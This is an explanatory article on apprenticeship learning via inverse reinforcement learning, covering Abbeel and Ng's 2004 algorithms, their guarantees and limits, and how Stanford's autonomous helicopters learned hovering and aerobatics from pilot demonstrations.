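# Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning and the Stanford autonomous helicopter

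## Hand-written rewards and the first helicopters, 2000 to 2003

Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning is a method by which a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations without being told what the expert is trying to achieve. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced it in 2004 in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Around the same time, Ng's group at Stanford University taught model helicopters to fly by themselves, at first only to hover and later to perform aerobatics that a human pilot had demonstrated. The first helicopters flew before the algorithm existed, using goals that engineers had written by hand, though people often credit the algorithm with those flights.

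### A helicopter told to hover

Both lines of work are based on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions made in sequence. For a helicopter that has to hover over a spot, the state at any moment is its position, orientation, speed and rate of turn. A policy, which engineers call a controller, is a rule that picks an action for each state, here a setting of the control sticks. The action moves the helicopter to a new state, which depends partly on chance because the wind also affects it. A reward function gives each state a number for how desirable it is, high over the spot and low ten meters away.

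What counts is the reward over the whole flight. The value of a policy π from a starting state $s_0$ is the expected total

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = E\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right]$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At fifty decisions a second, a γ of 0.999 would give a reward ten seconds away about 60 percent of the weight of a reward now. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the search for a policy with as high a value as possible, usually by trial and error in the world or in a simulator.

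Most of this describes the machine and the air around it, and an engineer can measure it. But someone has to choose the reward, by deciding what the helicopter should do.

### The Yamaha R-50

In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Ng, Kim and colleagues reported a case where that decision was fairly easy. Their helicopter was a Yamaha R-50, about 3.6 meters long. Fifty times a second, an onboard computer combined data from satellite positioning, motion sensors and a compass into twelve numbers for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. The policy used these numbers to set four controls. Two tilt the plane of the main rotor, and the other two change the thrust of the main rotor and the tail rotor.

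The team first recorded data from a human pilot flying the helicopter. They used 339 seconds of it to fit a dynamics model, a simulator that predicts the helicopter's next state from its current state and the controls, and kept another 140 seconds to test the model. For each prediction, the model fits a linear relation to the recorded data, giving the most weight to moments most like the current one, and then adds random noise. The team used the pilot's data only to build and test this model, and did not train the policy to imitate the pilot.

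The goal came from a formula. For a desired position $(x^*, y^*, z^*)$ and heading $\omega^*$, the reward was

$$R(s) = -\left[\alpha_x (x-x^*)^2 + \alpha_y (y-y^*)^2 + \alpha_z (z-z^*)^2 + \alpha_{\dot x}\dot x^2 + \alpha_{\dot y}\dot y^2 + \alpha_{\dot z}\dot z^2 + \alpha_\omega(\omega-\omega^*)^2\right]$$

with a similar quadratic penalty on the controls, to discourage abrupt movements. The dotted terms are velocities. Each α is a weight, and the team set the weights so that every term came out at roughly the same order of magnitude. This is closer to a conversion of units than to a judgment about how many centimeters of drift are worth a degree of heading. There was one more term, which the team put in a footnote: when the simulated helicopter reached a state where the regression broke down numerically, the program declared a crash and charged 50,000 points.

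To find a good policy, the team used PEGASUS, an earlier algorithm by Ng and Michael Jordan. It scores each policy by its average reward over many simulated flights, drawing all the random numbers in advance and reusing them for every policy. Each candidate then meets the same gusts, so the score is a deterministic function of the policy's adjustable weights, and standard hill-climbing can improve it. The team scored each candidate on 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds. With new random numbers for each evaluation, the same policy scores differently each time, and in the team's experiments this approach failed to produce any reasonable controller.

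On its first flight, the learned policy kept the helicopter stable. Ng and colleagues also plotted its hover against that of their pilot, whom Yamaha had trained and licensed to fly the R-50, and the policy held position and speed more steadily. The comparison covers only about thirty seconds of flight and one pilot, so it is weak evidence that the policy hovers better than people in general, but it is good evidence that the reward formula captured what people mean by a hover.

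The team then took the first three maneuvers from the hardest class of the Academy of Model Aeronautics' annual competition. In one, the helicopter flies backwards around an upright triangle, with pirouettes on the way. In another, it flies in a circle with its nose always towards the center. In the last, it flies around a vertical rectangle, with two pirouettes. The natural way to fly such a path is to move the hover point slowly along it so that the helicopter follows.

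The hover formula was unsuitable for these maneuvers because a helicopter following a moving point always trails slightly behind it. The formula would penalize the gap even on a perfectly flown path, and the search might then favor more aggressive flying to close a harmless gap. The team changed the reward to penalize distance from the nearest appropriate point on the path and added a bonus for progress along it. They also let the algorithm learn a delay in the vertical commands, because the helicopter climbs much faster than it moves sideways and so curved away from the intended diagonal lines. After these changes, it flew all three maneuvers "fairly accurately", in the team's words.

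In December 2003 Ng's group at Stanford made a helicopter hover upside down, using much the same method as before. The group fitted a model to 391 seconds of flight data, wrote a reward by hand and had a computer search for the policy. The inverted flight took place less than 72 hours after the hardware was complete. An inverted hover looks far more impressive than an upright one, but its reward is nearly the same, since it still penalizes straying and differs in the desired orientation.

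### Tasks that are hard to score

The target in a hover is fixed. Every term in the reward compares a measurement with a known correct value, and the errors mostly shrink together, so rough weights are enough. In driving, the goals constantly conflict, because a driver wants to arrive soon but also keep a distance from the car ahead, stay out of the wrong lane and avoid hard braking. Abbeel and Ng gave driving as their example of a task where it is difficult to specify the trade-offs. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example of deciding exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

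*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give the car +1 whenever its speed gets closer to that of the traffic near the junction, and −1 whenever the difference grows. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each term added to fix such an omission brings another number to tune by trial and error.

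A flip is hard to score for a different reason. The right position, tilt and speed change at every instant, so the quadratic penalty needs a full sequence of target values that a real helicopter can fly. A skilled pilot can do a flip, and a spectator can usually tell a good one from a bad one, but neither could write out that sequence.

### Copying the expert

When an expert can do the task, the simplest approach is to copy the expert. Behavioral cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a function from states to actions, training on demonstrations that pair each state with the action the expert took there. It requires no reward function or simulator.

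In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, lecture slides from Brown University, Ron Parr (2024) lists simplicity as the advantage of copying an expert's actions and a lack of robustness as the weakness, because the training data cover only a limited range of states. A good pilot who hovers a helicopter for five minutes hardly ever lets it tilt badly or drift far off, so the recording holds almost no examples of how to recover. The copy is never exact, so small errors carry the helicopter slightly outside the states the pilot visited. There the copied policy has less data to go on and is likely to err more, which takes the helicopter further out.

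A copied policy also depends on the machine it came from. With a heavier payload the same stick movements give a different flight, while the wish to stay over the spot remains what it was. This is the main argument for learning the reward instead, which Ng and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, called "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Later experiments bear them out in part. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, summarize a 2013 comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in which methods that estimated a reward clearly won when the dynamics changed or the reward was simple. With fixed dynamics and a complicated reward, direct copying did better, since the estimate of the reward mostly added error. (The same researchers found in 2017 that a good representation of the reward and the dynamics could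 reverse this last result.)

### Working back to the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain given behavior. The idea has roots in control theory. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for all the performance measures under which a given control law is optimal, and answered the question for a class of linear systems with a single control. Russell posed the problem for learning agents in 1998, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit him with already recognizing that behavior alone does not determine the reward. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

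Their central result is a test for whether a given reward makes a given policy optimal. Suppose there are finitely many states, and number the actions so that the expert's choice in every state has the name $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and let $R$ be the list of rewards, one per state. The values of the states under the expert's policy satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, since the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Solving for $V$ gives

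$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$$

The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation pays, that is, when in every state $a_1$ leads on average to at least as much value as any other action $a$ would. In symbols, $P_{a_1}V \succeq P_aV$, where the curved sign means that the inequality holds for every state. Put in the expression for $V$ and the condition becomes

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

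If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever the expert did. Under this reward, hovering and diving into the ground are equally good. A reward of 7 in every state satisfies the condition for the same reason. Multiplying any reward that satisfies the condition by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change which policies are optimal.

A simple example shows how little an expert's behavior reveals about the reward. There are two states, on target and off target, and two actions: correcting, which always leads to the target, and idling, which always leads off it. The expert always corrects. This policy is optimal exactly when $R_{\text{on}} \ge R_{\text{off}}$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this condition, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and −50,000. The expert's behavior therefore shows that being on target is no worse than being off it, but not how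 much better it is.

Ng and Russell had to add a preference among the solutions. They chose a reward that maximizes the margin in value between the expert's action and the next-best action, summed over the states. They capped the size of the rewards because scaling them up would otherwise widen the margin without limit. They also subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, to favor rewards that are zero in most states. The resulting problem is a linear program, which standard methods solve quickly.

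Ng and Russell called these rules heuristics. They are sensible, but they carry no information about the expert. In the toy case, the program returns the largest allowed reward on target and the largest allowed penalty off it for any λ below 2. Above 2, the reward is again zero everywhere. The condition also assumes known transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when these probabilities are estimated from data, earlier methods did not guarantee that the reward they found would make the expert's policy optimal in the real system.

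For a real pilot, only recordings are available, and they don't show what the pilot would do in every state. Ng and Russell's third algorithm handles this case. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state such as height or speed, and searches for the weights. It starts with an arbitrary policy and picks weights between −1 and 1 that make the expert's score exceed that policy's score by as much as possible. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights. The algorithm adds this policy to the list and picks weights again, comparing the expert with every policy on the list.

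Parr considers this algorithm an important first step, but not very practical or efficient. Adams and colleagues describe its loop as running for a set number of rounds or until some measure of convergence is met. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng examined how close the resulting policy would come to the expert, and after how many rounds.

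## The 2004 paper: matching an expert without knowing the reward

Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithms were designed to find a reward first and then a policy. Abbeel and Ng instead required the learner to perform about as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, which it can do without identifying that reward.

### Why matching the features is enough

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, as in Ng and Russell's third algorithm. Each feature is between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature could be 1 whenever the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and another could be 1 during a collision. The weights are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

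Under this assumption the value of a policy splits into two parts:

$$V(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\right] = w\cdot E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right] = w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average. The only unknown part of the reward is $w$. The feature expectations depend only on behavior, so an observer can estimate the expert's, $\mu_E$, by averaging over recorded demonstrations.

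Suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then for any allowed weights

$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. So the learner earns within ε of the expert under every reward of this form, and the true reward is one of them. The ambiguity that forced Ng and Russell to add a preference among rewards doesn't affect this guarantee. The guarantee also holds if the expert isn't optimal.

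### The max-margin algorithm

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng use much the same loop as Ng and Russell's third algorithm, with a precise rule for when to stop.

1. Take any policy and compute its feature expectations, by simulation if necessary.
2. Find the weights $w$, forming a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin $t$.
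3. If $t$ is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$, add it to the list with its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

In symbols, with $j$ running over the policies on the list, step 2 computes

$$t = \max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\ \min_j\ w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu^{(j)})$$

Ng and Russell had limited each weight separately. Limiting the length of the whole vector instead turns step 2 from a linear program into a quadratic one. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Limiting the length also makes $t$ the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture of the policies on the list.

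To run a mixture, the learner picks one policy at random at the start, with fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by those probabilities. The algorithm needs mixtures because no single policy on the list has to come close to the expert's feature expectations. When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list earns at least the expert's total minus ε for any given $w$, but which policy does so depends on $w$, which is unknown.

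Abbeel and Ng gave two ways to choose what to run from the policies the algorithm finds. A person can examine the policies and choose one that performs acceptably. With $k$ features, the person needs to examine at most $k+1$ of them. Or a program can compute the mixture of policies nearest to the expert and run that. The mixture matches the expert only on average over many runs. If the expert divides every trip evenly between two lanes, the learner may pick one lane at random before each trip and stay in it. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to replace any mixture with a single policy of equal value. In each state, the new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to how often the mixture takes it there, with later visits discounted.

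### The projection version, with two features

A simpler version avoids the quadratic program. It tracks one point, $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mixture. The weights for the next round are the difference between the expert's feature expectations and this point, $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights. The algorithm then moves $\bar\mu$ along the line towards the new policy's feature expectations, to the point closest to $\mu_E$.

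Suppose there are three policies to choose from, with feature expectations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the expert's are (0.5, 0.3). The search starts from (0, 0).

| Round | Weights $w$ | Best policy for $w$ | New mixture $\bar\mu$ | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) | 0.583 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.3) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.300 |
| 2 | (0, 0.3) | (0, 1) | (0.38, 0.24) | 0.134 |
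| 3 | (0.12, 0.06) | (1, 0) | (0.464, 0.207) | 0.099 |

In the first round, (1, 0) earns 0.5 and (0, 1) earns 0.3, so reinforcement learning returns (1, 0). An equal mixture of (0, 0) and (1, 0) then matches the expert on the first feature but has none of the second, so the next weights reward only the second. A mixture of 20 percent (0, 0), 50 percent (1, 0) and 30 percent (0, 1) matches the expert exactly. The max-margin version would find it after round 2 because it recomputes all the proportions every round, while the projection version only blends one new policy into its existing mixture.

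None of the three policies is close to the expert by itself. The nearest are (0, 0) and (1, 0), both 0.583 away. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of Stanford courses, teaches a version of the algorithm that returns the single policy on the list whose features best match the expert's. In this example, that policy would be no closer to the expert than the starting policy, even though the margin has fallen to zero.

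### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Each round brings the mixture closer, for a geometric reason. Put the origin at the current mixture, so that $w$ is an arrow of length $d$ from the origin to the expert. The new policy is the best available for $w$, so it earns at least as much as the expert does under $w$. Its point therefore lies at least as far along the arrow as the expert, though perhaps well off to one side. A line from the origin to such a point makes less than a right angle with the arrow, so it must pass closer to the expert than the origin is. How much closer depends on how far to the side the point can lie. Every feature expectation is between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so no two points are further apart than $D = \sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$, and it follows that

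$$\frac{\text{new distance}}{d} \le \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2+d^2}}$$

As long as $d$ is above ε, this ratio stays below a fixed number smaller than 1. Abbeel and Ng's first theorem follows: both versions stop after at most

$$O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. Their second theorem allows for the fact that demonstrations give only an estimate of $\mu_E$. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner earns no less than the expert's total minus ε, provided that the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

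$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

If γ is 0.99, the total reward can reach 1/(1−γ) = 100, so an error of 10 percent of that range is ε = 10. With 64 features and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 12,800 × 7.85, or about 100,000 demonstrations, which is too many to ask of a pilot.

This number is large partly because of the method of proof. The proof makes the whole vector of estimates accurate in straight-line distance, but if the weights sum to at most 1, each feature's estimate only needs to be about right separately. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire proved a bound without the factor $k$ for their own algorithm and believed it also holds for the projection version. With the same numbers, their bound comes to about 14,000, which is still large.

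### The gridworld

In practice the algorithm needed far fewer. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region to indicate whether the agent was there. Each region had a 10 percent chance of having a positive reward of random size, and otherwise had none. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30 percent of the time it moved at random instead. The expert followed the optimal policy.

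The three baseline methods copy the expert directly. The simplest repeats what the expert did in the same cell and acts at random in cells the expert never visited. The other two use only the region the cell is in. One chooses each action with the same frequency as the expert did in that region, and the other always takes the expert's most common action there.

The 2004 algorithm came close to the expert's score with only a few demonstrations. The methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more, and those that used one rule per region never reached the expert's level, because such rules cannot express the expert's policy. When Abbeel and Ng specified which regions carried a reward, but not how large it was, the algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations.

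This comparison counts only demonstrations. The algorithm also had an exact model of the grid and an exact method for solving it, and the copiers used neither. The algorithm's score was that of the best policy on its list, which a user could identify only by knowing the true reward. The grid is also much easier for estimation than some cases the theorem has to cover. Exactly one of the 64 features is on at any moment, so the errors in their estimates can't all be large together, and a few hundred demonstrations would bring the typical error down to the level the proof requires.

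### Five ways to drive

The second experiment had no true reward. On a simulated highway, the learner's car traveled at a fixed 25 meters a second, faster than all other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features described its position and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and a person then picked a policy by inspection.

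The "nice" driver avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, and the "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" leaves the road to avoid cars in the right lane. "Right lane nasty" drives off the road on the right and swerves back to hit them. "Middle lane" stays in the middle and ignores everyone else, crashing into whatever is there. The feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng published read roughly as shares of driving time:

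| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learner | Weight on collisions | Main position, demonstrator and learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 | right lane, 0.598 and 0.604 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.2340 | right lane, 0.470 and 0.576 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 | right lane, 0.706 and 0.745 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.1079 | off-road right, 0.706 and 0.733 |
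| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.0094 | middle lane, 1.000 and 1.000 |

The nasty learner spent slightly more of its time in collisions than its teacher did. It matched the teacher's lane choice less closely, spending 32 percent of the time in the middle lane compared with the teacher's 47 percent. Still, two minutes of demonstration were clearly enough for it to learn the purpose of the driving. The result also shows that the algorithm followed the demonstrations rather than a built-in idea of good driving, so it will copy a bad purpose as readily as a good one.

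Abbeel and Ng reported a qualitative match in all five styles. They could not score the match without a true reward. Because a person chose the final policies, the experiment tests the algorithm and that person's judgment together.

### Limits of the guarantee

The algorithm is not guaranteed to recover the reward. In the two-feature example, the weights change direction in every round because they describe the remaining gap between the current mixture and the expert. No reward except zero would make that expert optimal, since the point (0.5, 0.3) lies inside the triangle of policies and some corner always earns a higher reward, but the learner still matches the expert. The driving weights mostly look sensible, as Abbeel and Ng noted, but the middle-lane driver, who ignored other cars, still got a slightly positive weight on hitting them.

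The guarantee also keeps the learner from doing much better than the expert, because a mixture that matches the expert earns within ε of what the expert earns. As Syed and Schapire pointed out, the apprentice of a poor expert will therefore do almost as badly. Choosing a policy by hand avoids this upper limit. If only the first feature mattered in the example, the policy (1, 0) would earn twice as much as the expert. Syed and Schapire removed the limit by having the designer say in advance which features are good and which are bad. Their algorithm looks for the mixture with the largest advantage over the expert under the least favorable weights that fit those signs. Sometimes that mixture beats the expert whatever the weights are.

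Someone also has to supply the features. If the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum of them, the damage is limited, because the learner's loss grows in proportion to the largest difference. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, objected that the designer must also know the right scale for each feature. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (0, 1), the learner's are (−0.01, 1), and both features count equally. The learner then earns 1 percent less than the expert. But if each unit of the first feature counts a thousand times as much, the expert still earns 1, while the learner earns 1 − 10 = −9.

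The theorem still holds, because it assumes that the weights are small in the units the designer chose. But a designer can't check that assumption without knowing something about the weights, and the method was used because they weren't known. An exact match would remain exact in any units, so the difficulty is deciding what counts as close. Ng's helicopter team had faced a similar problem in 2003, when it scaled the terms of its hover reward to roughly equal size.

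Neu and Szepesvári's experiments support them less firmly than their example does. On a 10 by 10 grid, the max-margin algorithm's average error was 0.047 with the original features, 0.070 after a random linear transformation of them, and 0.247 with added noise. Their own method, which adjusts the reward until the resulting policy chooses the expert's actions, stayed below 0.02 in all three conditions. However, the error measures disagreement with the expert's actions, which the 2004 algorithm does not try to minimize. The 0.047 average also has a deviation of 0.148, so the rise to 0.070 means little, though the rise to 0.247 is harder to dismiss.

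The main practical drawback is that every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Neu and Szepesvári call this a significant barrier for such methods, including theirs. With the numbers used above (64 features, γ of 0.99, ε of 10), Abbeel and Ng's proof allows for about 56,000 rounds. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues improved on this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2020) by recognizing the projection version as an instance of Frank and Wolfe's 1956 method for minimizing a smooth convex function over a convex set. Each step of that method finds the point of the set that lies furthest in the downhill direction and moves part of the way there. Here the function is half the squared distance to the expert, and the set contains the feature expectations of every possible mixture of policies. The set's corners come from deterministic policies, and the gridworld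 has $4^{16{,}384}$ of these, far too many to list. But the method can find the best corner in a given direction without listing them, by solving a reinforcement learning problem with a given reward.

Known results about Frank–Wolfe then give a bound of $O(k/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2))$, without the logarithm. In the same case that is about 26,000 rounds, so the practical gain is modest. A larger improvement comes from "away steps", which take weight off a policy from an earlier round that the final mixture doesn't need. With them, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, at a rate that depends on the shape of the set. In the two-feature example, an away step after round 2 would take weight off (0, 0) and cut the distance from 0.134 to 0.013, while an ordinary step would cut it to 0.099. The rule for choosing between the two steps is tied at that point. Away steps also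 converged faster in Zahavy and colleagues' tests on a small grid and a driving simulator.

Syed and colleagues replaced the loop with a single linear program over how often the learner takes each action in each state, an idea Abbeel and Ng had suggested at the end of their paper. It ran up to a hundred times faster than Syed and Schapire's algorithm, but it needs a variable for every state-action pair, which rules out exact solutions for large problems. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) keeps the original loop but modifies it so that each round's policy only has to be close to optimal.

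All of these methods require information about how the world responds to the learner's actions, because they evaluate policies that nobody has demonstrated. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019), most papers treat this as a separate supervised learning problem, first fitting a model of the dynamics to data and then running the algorithm on that model as if it were the world.

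## The aerobatic flights, 2005 to 2010, and what they learned from the pilot

A recording of a pilot's flight can supply a dynamics model, the weights in the reward, and a target trajectory. The dynamics model describes how the helicopter responds to the controls, the weights describe how the pilot trades one kind of error against another, and the trajectory is the path through positions, orientations and speeds. For its aerobatics, the Stanford group always learned the dynamics model from a pilot's flights. In 2006 it tried to learn the weights with the 2004 algorithm but ended up choosing them by hand. From 2007 it also took the target trajectory from the pilot, and it flew its hardest maneuvers in this period.

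### Learning the dynamics without dangerous experiments

Standard algorithms for learning unknown dynamics, such as the E³ algorithm of Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, deliberately steer a system into states that the current model predicts badly. For a helicopter, some of those states lead to a crash. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, mentioned that their project's first crash happened during exploration by a human pilot, who moved the sticks through their extreme ranges. The strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

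Their own procedure has no exploration step:

1. A teacher demonstrates the task while a computer records the states and the controls.
2. The computer fits a dynamics model to all the data so far and finds the best policy for that model.
3. The team flies the policy. If it does about as well as the teacher, they stop. Otherwise they add the new flight to the data and go back to step 2.

Every policy they fly is therefore their best attempt at the task so far. None of the many dozens had jerked the helicopter back and forth as that pilot did.

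Abbeel and Ng proved that, with high probability, the loop ends with a policy almost as good as the teacher's, after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The demonstrations make the model accurate in the states the teacher usually visits, so it predicts the teacher's score correctly. The new policy has the highest predicted score of any policy, so that score is at least as high as the teacher's. If the policy does clearly worse than the teacher in flight, the prediction was wrong, and the helicopter must have passed through states where the model is inaccurate. Data from that flight improve the model there, and this can happen only a limited number of times. The model doesn't have to be accurate in states that no good policy visits. The teacher doesn't have to be excellent, as long as the demonstrations pass through the states a good policy needs.

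The proof is a poor guide to how long the loop takes. For a small problem with 100 states, four actions and 100 steps, each earning at most 1 point, the proof requires about 5 × 10¹⁸ demonstrations to come within 10 points of the teacher with 95 percent confidence. It also assumes either finitely many states or dynamics that are linear in known features. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng conceded that a similar assumption was highly unlikely to hold for their helicopter. The loop needed at most three rounds for the 2006 flights.

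### Flips, rolls and funnels with hand-set weights

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reported four maneuvers that no autonomous helicopter had completed before: a forward flip and a sideways roll, both at low speed, and two kinds of funnel. Halfway through a flip, the helicopter is upside down and has lost height. It then reverses the angle of its rotor blades so that the rotor pushes it back up.

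In a tail-in funnel, the helicopter flies sideways around a circle with its tail towards the center, leaning back so that the rotor's thrust also pulls it inward. The angle of lean θ must satisfy tan θ = v²/(rg), where v is the speed, r the radius and g the acceleration of gravity. The group flew a circle of 5 meters radius at 5.3 meters a second, which requires a lean of about 30 degrees. Over twelve circuits, the root-mean-square (RMS) position error was 1.5 meters. Abbeel and colleagues wrote that expert pilots can keep this up for one or two circuits at most, but they gave no measurements of a pilot.

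The model for the flips and rolls came from five minutes of upright flight, during which the pilot swept each control through a range of movements. Upright data were enough because, once the model accounts for gravity, the other forces on a helicopter don't depend on which way up it is. The funnels needed two more rounds of the 2005 loop.

The group computed a controller from the model and a reward using the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method that finds the best controller when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. Because a helicopter's dynamics are not linear, the program approximated them as linear around the target trajectory, computed the best controller for that approximation, and repeated the process around the flight that controller produced.

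The reward had 24 features, which were the squares of deviations from a hand-written target trajectory, control inputs, changes in those inputs from one step to the next, and errors accumulated over time. The relative weights of these features were critical, so the group recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm on it to find them. The algorithm's intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly.

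A likely reason is that each round's weights describe only the remaining gap to the expert, so the best policy for those weights can be extreme. An extreme policy does no harm in a simulator, but a real helicopter has to fly one policy at a time.

The group compared the controller with the pilot, as the 2004 algorithm did, but set the reward weights by hand. They looked for the features on which the two differed most, and raised or lowered the weights on those features. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in the simulator. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it did not do when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty on changes in the controls. The same weights also worked for the roll.

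### Inferring the flight the pilot intended

The group later described its 2006 flips and rolls as novice-level. Their weak point was the hand-written target trajectory. According to Stanford's project page, in June 2007 the helicopter flew flips based on a single demonstration, and in September it flew flips based on several. Coates, Abbeel and Ng published the method for combining several demonstrations in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008).

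Averaging the recordings moment by moment doesn't work. Suppose that after one second the helicopter is upside down in one recording but still level in another, where the maneuver started later. The average is a helicopter on its side, which matches neither flight at that moment. The averaged flight may also be physically impossible.

Coates and colleagues instead treated each demonstration as a distorted copy of one hidden trajectory, the flight that the pilot was trying to make. Let $z_t$ be the state and controls at step $t$ of that flight, and $y_j$ the state and controls at step $j$ of a recording. Then

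$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + \beta_t + \text{noise}, \qquad y_j = z_{\tau(j)} + \delta_j + \text{noise}$$

The first equation requires the intended flight to obey a crude dynamics model $f$, with a slowly changing correction $\beta_t$. In the second, $\tau(j)$ is the moment in the intended flight that corresponds to step $j$ of the recording, which allows the pilot to run early or late. The term $\delta_j$ is a gradual drift in position. The noise covers the pilot's other errors and sensor errors. Engineers can also add advice, such as that a flip should stay in one place, by treating it as another noisy measurement.

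The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The pilot flies for about 20 minutes, and the computer fits the crude model. All later maneuvers can use the same model.
2. The pilot demonstrates the maneuver about ten times, and the team keeps roughly the best five recordings.
3. Starting from a rough alignment in time, a Kalman smoother estimates the hidden trajectory. This is a standard method for estimating a changing state from noisy measurements taken before and after each moment.
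4. The program uses the result to update its estimates of the noise. Together with step 3, this is one round of expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model's parameters.
5. Dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition for matching recordings made at different speeds, realigns each demonstration with the new estimate. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until the results settle.
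6. The program fits a separate dynamics model for each moment of the maneuver.
7. LQR computes a controller, and the helicopter flies. If the flight isn't good enough, the team adds its data and returns to step 6.

Step 6 matters because the crude model could be wrong by as much as 3 g (three times the acceleration of gravity) during aerobatics. The model leaves out, among other things, the air that the helicopter has stirred up. But once the recordings are aligned, the same errors appear at the same points of the maneuver. Abbeel, in *Apprenticeship Learning for Autonomous Flight and Surgical Robotics*, explained that the unmeasured conditions tend to repeat when the helicopter repeats a path, and compared this to muscle memory. The model for time $t$ therefore gives data from time $t'$ the weight $\exp(-(t-t')^2/\sigma^2)$, with σ between one and two seconds. If σ is one second, data from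 one second away get 37 percent of the full weight and data from two seconds away get 2 percent.

During the flight, a computer on the ground solved the LQR problem again 20 times a second, starting from the helicopter's actual state and looking two seconds ahead. Beyond those two seconds, it used costs computed before takeoff. Looking five seconds ahead worked better in simulation, but the computer was too slow for that, and two seconds was usually enough to bring the helicopter about 80 percent of the way back to its path. On a calm day the helicopter could complete an airshow without re-solving, though less accurately. In winds of around 20 miles an hour, some maneuvers succeeded only with re-solving.

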